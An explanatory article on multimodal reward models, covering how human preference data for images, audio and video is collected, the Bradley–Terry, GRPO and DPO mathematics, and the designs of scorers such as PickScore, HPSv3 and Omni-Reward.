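# Multimodal reward models: training image, audio and video systems on human preferences

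## What a multimodal reward model does

A multimodal reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response, at least one of which contains images, video or sound, and predicts how people would judge the response. It usually outputs a single score, with a higher score meaning that people are more likely to pick that response over another. Developers use these scores to train other systems, such as image generators or talking assistants. The system produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring responses more likely. The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and papers on it call the system being trained the policy.

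In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the modern form of RLHF to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of Atari games being played, and says ChatGPT made the method famous. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey of newer work, covers its use in image, video, 3D and audio generation.

### Why developers train a judge

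A program can mark an arithmetic problem by comparing the answer with the right one, but there is no answer key for a portrait or a tone of voice. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. A reader can say which poem is nicer, even though neither is the correct answer.

Image generators are usually diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image through many small steps. They learn to do this from noisy versions of existing images. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* that this training objective does not directly capture composition, texture or faithfulness to the prompt, which are much of what people care about in a picture.

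People do supply the missing judgement by hand for a few hundred samples, but a training run can produce far more. Suppose a run draws 16 images for each of 30,000 prompts. At ten seconds an image, one person would need more than 1,300 hours to rate all 480,000. The run would also have to stop after every batch and wait for ratings, because each update changes what the policy produces next. A reward model is trained on a limited number of human judgements and can then score any number of new samples.

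The method also relies on the fact that telling a good response from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, as Lambert notes. For example, someone who cannot draw a hand can still notice when an image shows one with six fingers.

The loop runs like this:

1. The current policy produces two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. People look or listen, and say which response they prefer. This yields a preference pair: one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.
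3. Developers fit the reward model so that it tends to give the chosen response the higher score.
4. The policy responds to fresh prompts, the reward model scores the results, and an algorithm updates the policy.

The process then repeats, because the updated policy produces outputs that nobody has compared yet. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Commercial image generators can easily collect such comparisons from their users. Midjourney shows users several images per prompt, and Lambert says that such companies train on which one the user picks.

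Xu and colleagues report that after one pass through the loop, the image generator Qwen-Image-2.0 gained 78 rating points in a text-to-image arena and 93 in an image-editing arena (an arena ranks models by side-by-side comparisons). On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point gain means the new version would beat the old one in about 61% of comparisons. *Wan-Image* (Mao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports only qualitatively that before a similar stage, outputs sometimes had distorted anatomy or unnatural composition, and that later ones looked more natural. Its evidence is a set of selected before-and-after pictures, which is weaker than a rating.

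Developers use a finished reward model in three main ways. It can provide the reward for online reinforcement learning, as in step four. It can score N sampled responses so that only the highest-scoring one is kept, a method called Best-of-N. It can also label preference pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on those pairs without reinforcement learning.

### Generated media and answers about media

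Multimodal reward models do two different jobs. One is scoring responses that are images, video clips or audio recordings. The other is scoring text responses to questions that include images, video or audio, as when someone uploads a photograph of a fuse box and asks which switch controls the kitchen. In the second job, the policy is a language model that accepts images, video or audio as input.

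*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divides reward modeling into nine tasks. In three, the model judges text answers about an image, a video or an audio clip. In five, it judges generated media: images, video, audio, 3D objects and edited images. The ninth task involves only text.

What counts as a good response differs between the two jobs. An answer about a photograph can be flatly false, and fluent wording can hide it. A picture generated from a text prompt has no source photograph to contradict, so people judge whether it matches the prompt and how it looks. (Editing falls in between, because an edit should leave the rest of the source image alone.)

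A reward model trained to judge text answers about images does not automatically judge generated images well, or the reverse. Jin and colleagues trained several reward models on different data, all starting from the same omni-modal model, which takes in text, images, audio and video. The version trained only on text answers about images matched the human verdict (first, second or tie) on 59.6% of comparisons between such answers, but on only 41.5% of comparisons between generated images. The version trained only on generated images and video scored 45.8% on text answers and 58.9% on generated images. A version trained on all of this data plus text-only pairs reached 60.2% and 58.4%, so a single reward model can do both jobs if its training data covers both.

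That result helps explain the interest in unified reward models, which *MSRL* (2026) describes as judging both text answers and generated images. Their training has to cover fairly specific kinds of comparison, though. *VA-Judger* (2026) argues that even broad image-and-video scorers lack training on comparisons of video with its soundtrack, which depend partly on whether picture and sound form one coherent event.

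### From a comparison to a score

People supply choices, and the training algorithm needs numbers. The usual bridge is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every item a positive strength. The chance that a judge picks A over B is then A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the rule becomes

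P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model supplies the scores, and training adjusts its weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one preference pair, that means making this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model scores two images for the same prompt at 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the first image a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 of being preferred. If the annotator chose the first image, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and the gradient on the scores is slightly more than twice as large.

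Because people disagree, the lowest possible average loss is above zero. If 69 people in 100 choose the first image, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 0.8. The gap therefore reflects the share of people who prefer the winner, not how much better the winner is. A small blemish that nearly everyone spots can produce a wider gap than a large difference in style that people disagree about.

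The formula also depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both, giving 11.2 and 10.4, leaves the probability at 0.69. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a reward model could add a different constant for every prompt and fit the data equally well. If a picture of a heron scores 1.2 and a picture of a kitchen, made for a different prompt, scores 0.4, the heron is not necessarily the better picture. In practice one network scores every prompt, so the constants are unlikely to differ wildly, but the loss does not require them to match.

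Reward models can also be trained on absolute ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. Xu and colleagues trained one scorer on pairs and another on human ratings from 1 to 5, then used each as the reward for training an image generator. They found that the scorer trained on ratings led to better-looking images, which they attribute to ratings recording how good an image is rather than only which of two is better. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison rests on example images and the two sets of annotations followed different instructions.

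### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to push the policy towards the highest score it can get. Developers nearly always add a brake. The standard objective is to maximise

(expected reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β is a weight that the developer sets. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's own responses y to a prompt x, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely have produced.

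Without the second term, the best possible policy would always answer each prompt with its single highest-scoring response. Its outputs would lose their variety, and there would no longer be good grounds for trusting the score, because a policy in training drifts away from the examples that the reward model learned from. The reward model must then extrapolate rather than interpolate, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Past some point, the score keeps rising but people stop seeing any improvement, which is called over-optimisation.

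The objective has an exact solution that shows what β does. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model produced the two earlier images, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, equally often, then β = 1 shifts the odds toward the first image by a factor of exp(0.8), about 2.2. The first image then accounts for 69% of the times either one appears, which matches the split among the annotators. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(8), nearly 3,000, and the second image almost disappears, although 31 in 100 annotators preferred it.

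Nobody can compute that solution directly for images or long answers, since it involves a sum over every possible response. Training approaches it in small steps instead, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm behind the Qwen-Image work. For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses, and the reward model scores them all. Each response then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

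Say four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.141, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the last image more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. (How to apply such an update to a diffusion model, which works through many small steps, is a problem of its own.)

Subtracting the group's mean reward works well with a Bradley–Terry score because any constant that the reward model adds for a given prompt appears in all four rewards and cancels. The subtraction also removes the absolute level of the rewards, so training still reinforces the least bad image in a group of four bad ones.

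Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 give exactly the same advantages as before, so a difference that may be only noise in the scorer changes the policy as much as a real one. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division for a related reason. Xu and colleagues keep the division and filter their training prompts by the range of rewards within each group.

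### Picking winners and labelling pairs

Best-of-N doesn't train the policy. The system generates, say, eight images, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one, so each request requires eight generations. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring outputs. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

Selecting responses by score can go wrong because scores for different prompts lack a common scale. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt only requires comparing responses to the same prompt, but keeping the five highest scores overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, the fifth prompt may have been left out only because the arbitrary constant in its scores was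 low. Filtering training data, which *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) lists alongside reinforcement learning as a use of reward models, can have the same problem if it relies on a fixed cut-off score.

DPO starts from the exact solution above and turns it around. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy: it equals β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term contains the sum that nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, and the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

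loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)))

At the start, the policy π equals the starting model π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ for the chosen response increases relative to the ratio for the rejected one.

DPO can train directly on human preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When there are too few human pairs, a reward model can supply more by scoring two responses from the policy and marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but Lambert cites several comparisons on language models in which it performed slightly worse. One likely reason is that the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, a limitation that Pan and colleagues also note. Developers can periodically sample and label new pairs from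 the updated policy, but this brings back some of the repeated sampling and scoring that DPO was meant to avoid.

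## Collecting human preferences for images, audio and video

Anyone building a preference dataset has to choose where the prompts come from, which systems produce the candidates, what to ask people, how many people to ask and what to do when they disagree. These choices determine which preferences end up in the data, and a reward model can learn only those preferences.

### The early image datasets

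Three research teams published large datasets of image preferences in 2023. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) used annotators hired through a professional labelling company and collected their comparisons in two months. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak et al., 2023) used an online app where people generated images from their own prompts and picked the one they liked better. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao et al., 2023) introduced the HPD v2 dataset, for which 50 contractors ranked images from several generators and seven more checked the work.

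| Dataset | Prompts | Comparisons | Who judged | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 8,878 | 136,892 | Trained annotators | Rate each image, then rank 4 to 9 of them |
| Pick-a-Pic (first training set) | 37,523 | 583,747 | 4,375 app users | Pick one of two, or call a tie |
| HPD v2 | about 108,000 | 798,090 | 50 contractors | Rank 4 images (9 or 10 in the test set) |

Comparison totals overstate the amount of independent human judgment in datasets built from rankings. Ranking four images yields six pairs, so 645,090 of HPD v2's comparisons come from 107,515 rankings, each by one person. If that person misjudges one image, up to three of the six pairs are wrong.

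The images come from generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E 2. These generators are now several generations old, but researchers still use the data. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on preference training for fast image generators, uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs.

*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced align-anything-200k, a preference dataset that covers text, images, audio and video across more than eight subtasks. The dataset includes written feedback as well as preference labels, because a choice between two responses gives limited information about what someone wanted.

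### Prompts and candidates

Researchers can take prompts from real users, but these can contain words that mean little to an annotator. Wu and colleagues looked at DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. About 28.5% included "artstation", the name of a website for artists, and 15% named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Users add such words because they can improve the output, but the words may do nothing in a generator with different training data.

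Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as plain sentences. One original asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, but also for realism and hyperrealism, which conflict with that style. The rewrite asks only for a regal depiction of Isis. This makes images easier to judge, but it drops the request for oil paint, so people's choices can't show whether they care if a generator follows that request.

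Kirstain and colleagues avoided this problem by having users judge the results of their own prompts. Users know what they had in mind, including what they left out of the prompt. When friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing (a prediction gets half a point if either it or the user's choice is a tie, but not both). PickScore, a reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on the users' choices, scored 70.5%. Outsiders evidently miss a lot of what users want. It is less clear that PickScore does better than they do, because the test had only 500 examples and the 2.5-point gap could be chance.

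The drawback of an open web app is uneven data. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples came from prompts that occurred more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight in training to offset this imbalance. They also banned users who clicked implausibly fast.

Candidates should differ enough for people to see a difference, but probably not much more. In HPD v2, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pairs of the first kind give more consistent labels, but the second kind is closer to what a reward model will score in reinforcement learning, where all the responses to a prompt come from the same policy.

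It also matters whether a dataset includes very good images. *HPSv3* (2025) points out that HPD v2 had no high-quality photographs, and so no examples of how good an image could be. The newer dataset adds 57,759 such photographs, images from more recent generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and the choices of Midjourney users. An automatic aesthetic predictor selected the photographs by keeping the top 10% in each category, so an older model helped define "high quality" before any person saw the pictures.

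### What to ask

Kirstain and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both asked people which image they preferred, leaving each person to weigh how well an image matched the prompt against how good it looked. The resulting labels don't show why someone chose an image. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well.

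Xu, Liu and colleagues asked their annotators for more detail. The annotators rated each image on seven-point scales for its match to the prompt, its fidelity (whether it looked realistic, pleasing and free of errors) and its overall quality. They also ticked boxes for specific faults, then ranked the whole set of images. They marked 21% of images as having a malformed body, averaged over prompt categories.

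Separate criteria still have to be combined into one ranking, and someone must decide which take priority when they conflict. ImageReward instructed annotators to usually put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt, so a well-drawn horse can rank above a mangled zebra even though the prompt asked for a zebra. An image could still rank higher if it matched the prompt clearly better and was only slightly worse otherwise. The labels therefore mix the annotators' preferences with the researchers' policy, which is fine as long as whoever trains on them wants the same policy.

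Ties are another choice. Kirstain and colleagues piloted three versions of their app: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. Without a tie button, someone who sees no difference has to pick at random, and the reward model then tries to explain the pick. With one, the tie can go into Bradley–Terry training as half a vote each way. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

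loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is smallest when d = 0. The risk is that annotators will use ties to skip difficult comparisons. Xu, Liu and colleagues limited this by giving annotators five slots for ranking the images and allowing at most two images in a slot.

### How many raters

Two ImageReward annotators agreed on which image in a pair was better about 65% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed about 71% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so one person's choice is weak evidence of what most people would choose.

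In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how quickly extra raters help. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models, with two candidate answers to each. A speech synthesiser read the answers aloud in one neutral voice. The researchers randomly assigned US participants to read the answers or listen to them, and both groups read the earlier conversation as text. Each participant rated both answers in 20 exchanges on a slider from 1 to 100, and picked a winner or a tie for each exchange. After attention checks, 94 participants remained, which gave 8 to 10 ratings per spoken answer.

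Their measure is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or noise. For a single rater it was 0.31 for spoken answers and 0.24 for written ones, a difference that could be chance. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ratings of the spoken answers reach a reliability of 0.58 with three raters, and ratings of the written answers reach 0.56 with four. With nine raters, the figures rise to about 0.80 and 0.74. Broukhim and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as moderate and above 0.75 as good, so good labels cost about nine times as much as labels from a single rater.

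That doesn't mean every training pair needs nine raters. Wu and colleagues used one person for each training ranking in HPD v2 and ten for each test ranking, which is a sensible split. Random mistakes partly cancel when a reward model learns from hundreds of thousands of pairs, whereas a test set with wrong answers will mark good reward models down. (Shared biases don't cancel in either.)

Broukhim and colleagues also suggest using an AI model to decide where extra raters would help. They had GPT-4o rate the same answers. On the prompts where its ratings of two answers differed most, a single human rating matched the full panel's winner 76–78% of the time. Where its ratings differed least, this fell to 49–52%, no better than guessing. The researchers propose using two raters for the wide-gap prompts and three for the rest, which would cut the cost of rating the wide-gap prompts by about a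 third.

### What to do with disagreement

Annotators disagree partly because some are careless and partly because their tastes differ, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the labels alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested applicants and turned away those who agreed too little with the researchers and with the other annotators. This makes labels more consistent, but partly by excluding people who like different pictures. Wu and colleagues would still hire someone who did badly on the test if they could explain their choices. They hired 61% of applicants.

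When several people judge the same pair and disagree, the usual options are to take the majority verdict or to drop the pair. Taking the majority treats a 6–4 split like a unanimous vote, and dropping contested pairs leaves a dataset of easy cases. If the budget allows, it is better to keep the share of votes each item received, since Bradley–Terry training can use these shares.

A more ambitious option is to model each user's taste instead of an average. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, holding back 50 pairs per user for testing. Few datasets allow this, because it requires user identifiers and many judgements from each person.

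### The same answer, read and heard

Developers build many speech datasets by running written answers through a speech synthesiser and keeping the existing preference labels. This assumes that people would prefer the same answer when they hear it.

Broukhim and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing the answer that readers rated higher on average in each exchange with the one that listeners rated higher. The two groups agreed on 53 of the 100 exchanges, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

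Much of the disagreement between readers and listeners could be noise, so that number is weaker evidence against text labels than it seems. On a subset of 30 exchanges, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split the raters of one format into two random halves and compared the halves' winners. The two halves picked the same winner only 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners. The comparison is not exact, because the halves had fewer raters than the full groups and ratings on that subset were unusually noisy.

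The better evidence comes from a statistical model of the individual ratings, which accounts for differences between raters. It showed no general shift between reading and listening, but the effect of the format varied between prompts by more than noise would explain, with a standard deviation of about 13 points in the gap between two answers. Some of the largest reversals are easy to understand. When a prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the answer with three facts, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the one with a single fact, by 91 to 58, and one listener complained that the longer answer had gone off course. In another exchange, one answer ended with a stretch of invented dialogue. Readers barely minded, presumably because they could skip it, but listeners gave that answer 34 points and the other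 75.

Length mattered in both formats, but its effect on ratings was about 40% larger for readers. The second answer got a small boost of about 2.6 points in both. When readers declared a winner, the median gap between their two slider ratings was 34 points, compared with 20 for listeners. A developer who converts ratings into preference pairs by counting only gaps of at least 30 points as wins would therefore keep most of the readers' wins but discard most of the listeners'. Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting such cut-offs separately for each format, keeping the original ratings and balancing the order in which people hear the answers.

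A more expressive synthetic voice brought listeners' gaps closer to readers' gaps, so part of the difference depends on the voice used. The study also used answers written for the page and a sample from one country. It provides little evidence about natural speech, where tone and hesitation would matter too. Converting old text data to speech is common, and the results are a good reason to collect some new judgements from listeners before trusting the old labels, especially for long answers and answers that depend on an earlier turn. The preferred answer changed between text and speech on 68% of prompts that made sense only in context, compared with 35% of the others.

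### Pass or fail labels for video

Comparing two videos is slow, and the differences are often hard to weigh. For example, one clip may have a melting hand and the other a ball that falls upwards. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead had annotators watch one video at a time and mark it pass or fail on three criteria: whether the subject was deformed, whether the motion was physically plausible and whether the video matched the prompt. The annotators labelled 250,000 training videos and 50,000 test videos this way.

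To check the method, five annotators labelled a sample both ways. They agreed 77% of the time on pass or fail and 55% of the time on comparisons. Part of this gap reflects the number of possible answers, because two people choosing between fewer options will agree more often by luck. Fleiss's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance was 0.49 for pass-or-fail labels and 0.35 for comparisons. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 55% for the first task and 30% for the second. Agreement was still higher for single labels after the correction, but the gap was smaller than in the raw percentages.

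Lian and colleagues then turned the labels back into pairs. For a given criterion, they treated any passing video as better than any failing one, even if the two came from different prompts. A passing clip of a skateboarder can therefore be paired with a failing clip of a chef. This uses prompts with only one video, which ordinary pairing has to discard. Accuracy fell little, if at all. On deformity and physics, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were right on 79.5% of comparisons between videos from generators outside the training data, compared with 79.2% for those trained on same-prompt pairs.

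Cross-prompt pairs should also make scores comparable across prompts, since Bradley–Terry training on same-prompt pairs alone leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. However, the reward model may learn which prompts are hard. If most gymnastics clips fail, it can get many pairs right by giving gymnastics clips low scores, regardless of how well each one shows the gymnasts.

Ordinary training only pushes the scores of passing videos above those of failing ones, so one passing video may score far above another for no good reason, and a policy trained on these scores will learn to produce whatever raised the score. To prevent this, Lian and colleagues added pairs of two passing videos, treated as ties, with the half-and-half loss given earlier. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pulls them together.

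This could matter in GRPO. Suppose a group has two failing videos that both score −1 and two passing videos that score 1 and 5. The advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63, so the passing video that scored 1 gets no reinforcement. If both passing videos score 3 instead, the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1.

Lian and colleagues did not treat two failures as a tie, since one failure can be much worse than another. By their test, treating two passes as a tie makes sense if passing means that the two videos are equally good on that criterion. This is plausibly true for an intact hand but not for beauty, where forcing the scores together would discard real preferences.

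The tie pairs barely changed the reward model's accuracy, which went from 77.6% to 78.3%. They made more difference to the generator trained with it. Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, with a form of GRPO and scored the results on the human-fidelity part of VBench-2, an automatic benchmark:

| Reward used in training | Human fidelity |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.843 |
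| VideoAlign, an existing reward model | 0.870 |
| SoliReward, pass–fail pairs only | 0.869 |
| SoliReward, with fail–fail ties as well as passing ties | 0.870 |
| SoliReward, with passing ties | 0.900 |

Most of the gain from passing ties came from keeping a person's identity stable through the clip, where the score rose from 0.786 to 0.860. The anatomy score hardly changed, from 0.915 to 0.916. All of these scores are automatic, and no human panel compared the trained generators, so the experiment is better evidence for the labelling method than for any claim that people prefer the videos. The match-to-prompt criterion is also less reliable than the other two. The full reward model's accuracy on it fell from 79% on familiar generators to 60% on unfamiliar ones.

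### Labels written by other models

Human judgements are expensive, so many datasets now include some judgements from AI models. Jin and colleagues used both kinds in Omni-RewardData, the training data for their omni-modal reward models. It has 248,000 general preference pairs from existing datasets and 69,000 instruction-tuning pairs that each come with a written criterion.

| Task | General pairs | Pairs with a criterion |
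|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 50,000 | 24,277 |
| Text answers about images | 133,124 | 28,178 |
| Generated images | 52,944 | 17,064 |
| Generated video | 11,795 | none |
| Anything involving audio | none | none |

The general image pairs come from the HPD v2 and EvalMuse datasets, and Jin and colleagues describe them as human judgements. They make up about a fifth of the general part. The largest source is RLAIF-V, with 83,124 pairs. The "AIF" in its name stands for AI feedback. The remaining general pairs come from public collections for text, image questions and video.

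All the criteria are synthetic. Jin and colleagues took existing pairs and asked GPT-4o to write an instruction favouring one response, and the matching label. For instance, it might write that the user wants muted colours and mark the greyer picture as the winner. They then used GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemma-3-12B to check the labels.

The 69,000 added pairs seem to help a great deal. The reward model trained on all the data scored 65.36% on the team's own benchmark, compared with 58.67% for the one trained only on general preferences. But every comparison in that benchmark has a written criterion, and the added pairs are the part of the data used to train a reward model to apply one. The result shows that training with criteria helps on a test with criteria, but not that GPT-4o's labels are as good as human ones.

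Accuracy on text answers rose from 54.9% to 75.3%, and the four tasks with text answers account for over four-fifths of the total gain. Accuracy on generated images fell from 59.1% to 58.4%, despite the 17,000 added pairs about such images. One possible reason is that GPT-4o judges text better than images. On the same benchmark, it matched the human verdict for 78% of text comparisons but only 59% of image comparisons.

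A reward model trained on another model's labels is likely to miss the same errors as that model. If the labelling model can't detect a sixth finger, it will label the hand as normal, and collecting more labels from it won't fix that. Checking the labels with other models catches only the mistakes that those models don't share. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are closely related, so they probably share many.

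A bias that raises every rating by the same amount is less harmful, because it cancels out when the same rater scores both responses in a pair. Broukhim and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated written answers about 10 points higher than the people who had held the original conversations did, and its audio version rated spoken answers about 18 points higher. A constant bias like this distorts the comparison only if a developer mixes AI ratings of one response with human ratings of the other.

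AI labels also tend to be most dependable on pairs where one answer is obviously better, which are the pairs where people need them least. Human raters agreed with one another more when GPT-4o's labels showed a wider gap between two answers, though the correlation was modest (0.23 for audio and 0.38 for text). It makes sense to have a model label the obvious pairs and people label the close ones, plus a random sample of the obvious ones in case the model is confidently wrong.

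## Building the scorer

Once the preference pairs exist, a developer chooses a network to train on them. The main designs differ in how closely they can compare a response with its prompt, how much computing time each score takes, and whether they output anything besides a score.

### Image–text encoders

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, the reward models that came with the 2023 datasets, all adapt older networks for matching pictures with captions. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, which has two halves. The text half turns the prompt into a list of numbers, or vector, and the image half turns the picture into a vector of the same length. The score measures how closely the two line up:

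r(x, y) = τ × (t(x) · v(y))

Here t(x) is the text vector for prompt x, v(y) is the image vector for image y, and τ is a scaling constant. The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. CLIP initially gives an image a high score when the text describes it. Further training on human choices makes the score also reflect which images people like. The loss for this training is equivalent to Bradley–Terry when one of two images clearly wins. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a similar network that mixes text and image features, and a small final network then outputs the score.

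These models have about a billion parameters or fewer, so they take little compute to run. CLIP only has to compute the text vector once per prompt, however many images it scores.

CLIP-based scorers are limited because they summarise the whole picture in one vector. "A red cup on a blue book" and "a blue cup on a red book" contain the same words, and CLIP often gives them nearly the same vector. Its text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a long prompt has no effect on the score.

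Reward models built for a single task can still do well on it. When Jin and colleagues excluded ties from their benchmark, HPSv2 picked the human favourite in 73.7% of comparisons between generated images, more than any other model they tested, including GPT-4o at 69.6%. Some of the test images came from HPD v2, the dataset behind HPSv2, which probably helped. On edited images HPSv2 managed 60.9%, compared with GPT-4o's 73.9%, and on text answers it was right 49.2% of the time, which is about chance.

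### A language model with a scalar head

HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, and the language model processes these together with the words of the prompt. Words and patches interact at many layers, so the network is more likely to identify correctly which object is red.

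Developers usually turn such a model into a reward model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small "head" that outputs one number. The head takes the model's internal vector for the last token as input, because only that position has access to the whole prompt and response.

HPSv3 also estimates how uncertain each score is. If two images' average scores differ by 0.8, the higher-scoring image has a 69% chance of being preferred when the scores have no uncertainty, but about a 60% chance when each has a standard deviation of 2. The reward model can therefore predict a less certain preference without moving the average scores closer together.

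Jin and colleagues applied the scalar design to more kinds of media. To build Omni-RewardModel-BT, they started from the omni-modal model MiniCPM-o-2.6, froze its vision and audio encoders, and trained only the language model and the scalar head. They used the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The score can also depend on a criterion given in the system message. Changing the criterion from muted colours to bright ones, for example, should reverse the ranking of a grey picture and a vivid one. PickScore has no separate input for such a criterion.

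With ties included, the model's accuracy on Jin and colleagues' benchmark rose from 46.7% before training to 65.4%, but the 65.4% is slightly inflated. A scalar reward model has no output for a tie, so the researchers counted two scores as tied if they were close enough, and chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the test itself. Accuracy on text answers about audio also rose, from 60.5% to 70.6%, although the training data contained no audio. The audio encoder was frozen, so the improvement must come from how the language model uses the encoder's output.

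A scalar reward model scores each response in one pass and writes no text, which makes it fast. But a low score doesn't show whether the response misdescribed the image, reasoned badly or was rude.

### Scoring all the candidates together

An ordinary scalar reward model processes the same video again for every answer about it. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the question, the video and all N answers into a single input, with a marker between answers. The network runs once, and a small head outputs a score at the last token of each answer.

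Suppose a video takes 10,000 tokens and each of four answers takes 200. Scoring the answers separately means processing 40,800 tokens, while scoring them together means processing 10,800, or 3.8 times fewer. With an image of 1,000 tokens and four answers of 500 each, the totals are 6,000 and 3,000. Yang and colleagues measured speedups close to these ratios, up to 3.9 times for video and about 2 times for images with four answers. Scoring generated images together would save little, because each candidate is a different image and the candidates share only a short prompt.

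Their loss extends Bradley–Terry to N candidates:

loss = −log [exp(r(best)) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N))]

With two candidates, this loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. With scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, it is 0.55 if the first answer is the best and 2.55 if the last one is. It depends only on the best answer's score relative to the rest, so it doesn't directly train the model to order the other three. Yang and colleagues also tried a loss based on the full ranking, but it averaged 63.8% across six benchmarks, against 64.8% for the best-answer loss. GRPO uses the full order, because it pushes the policy hardest away from the worst response, so the full-ranking loss may be worth retesting for GRPO.

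Scoring answers together also lets the reward model compare them directly, but only in one direction. The language model processes text from left to right, so the fourth answer's score can depend on the first answer but not the reverse. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to discourage bias towards any position. An answer's score can still change depending on which other answers appear with it. That's harmless when GRPO compares responses within one group, but it makes a fixed cut-off score for filtering data even less reliable.

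How much the joint design helps accuracy depends on the starting model. Yang and colleagues trained joint and separate scorers on the same 73,000 examples. Starting from Molmo2-4B, the joint scorer averaged 64.8% and the separate one 54.0%. Starting from Qwen3-VL-4B, the joint scorer averaged 65.1% and the separate one 63.0%, but the separate scorer scored higher on all three benchmarks that compare pairs of answers about images.

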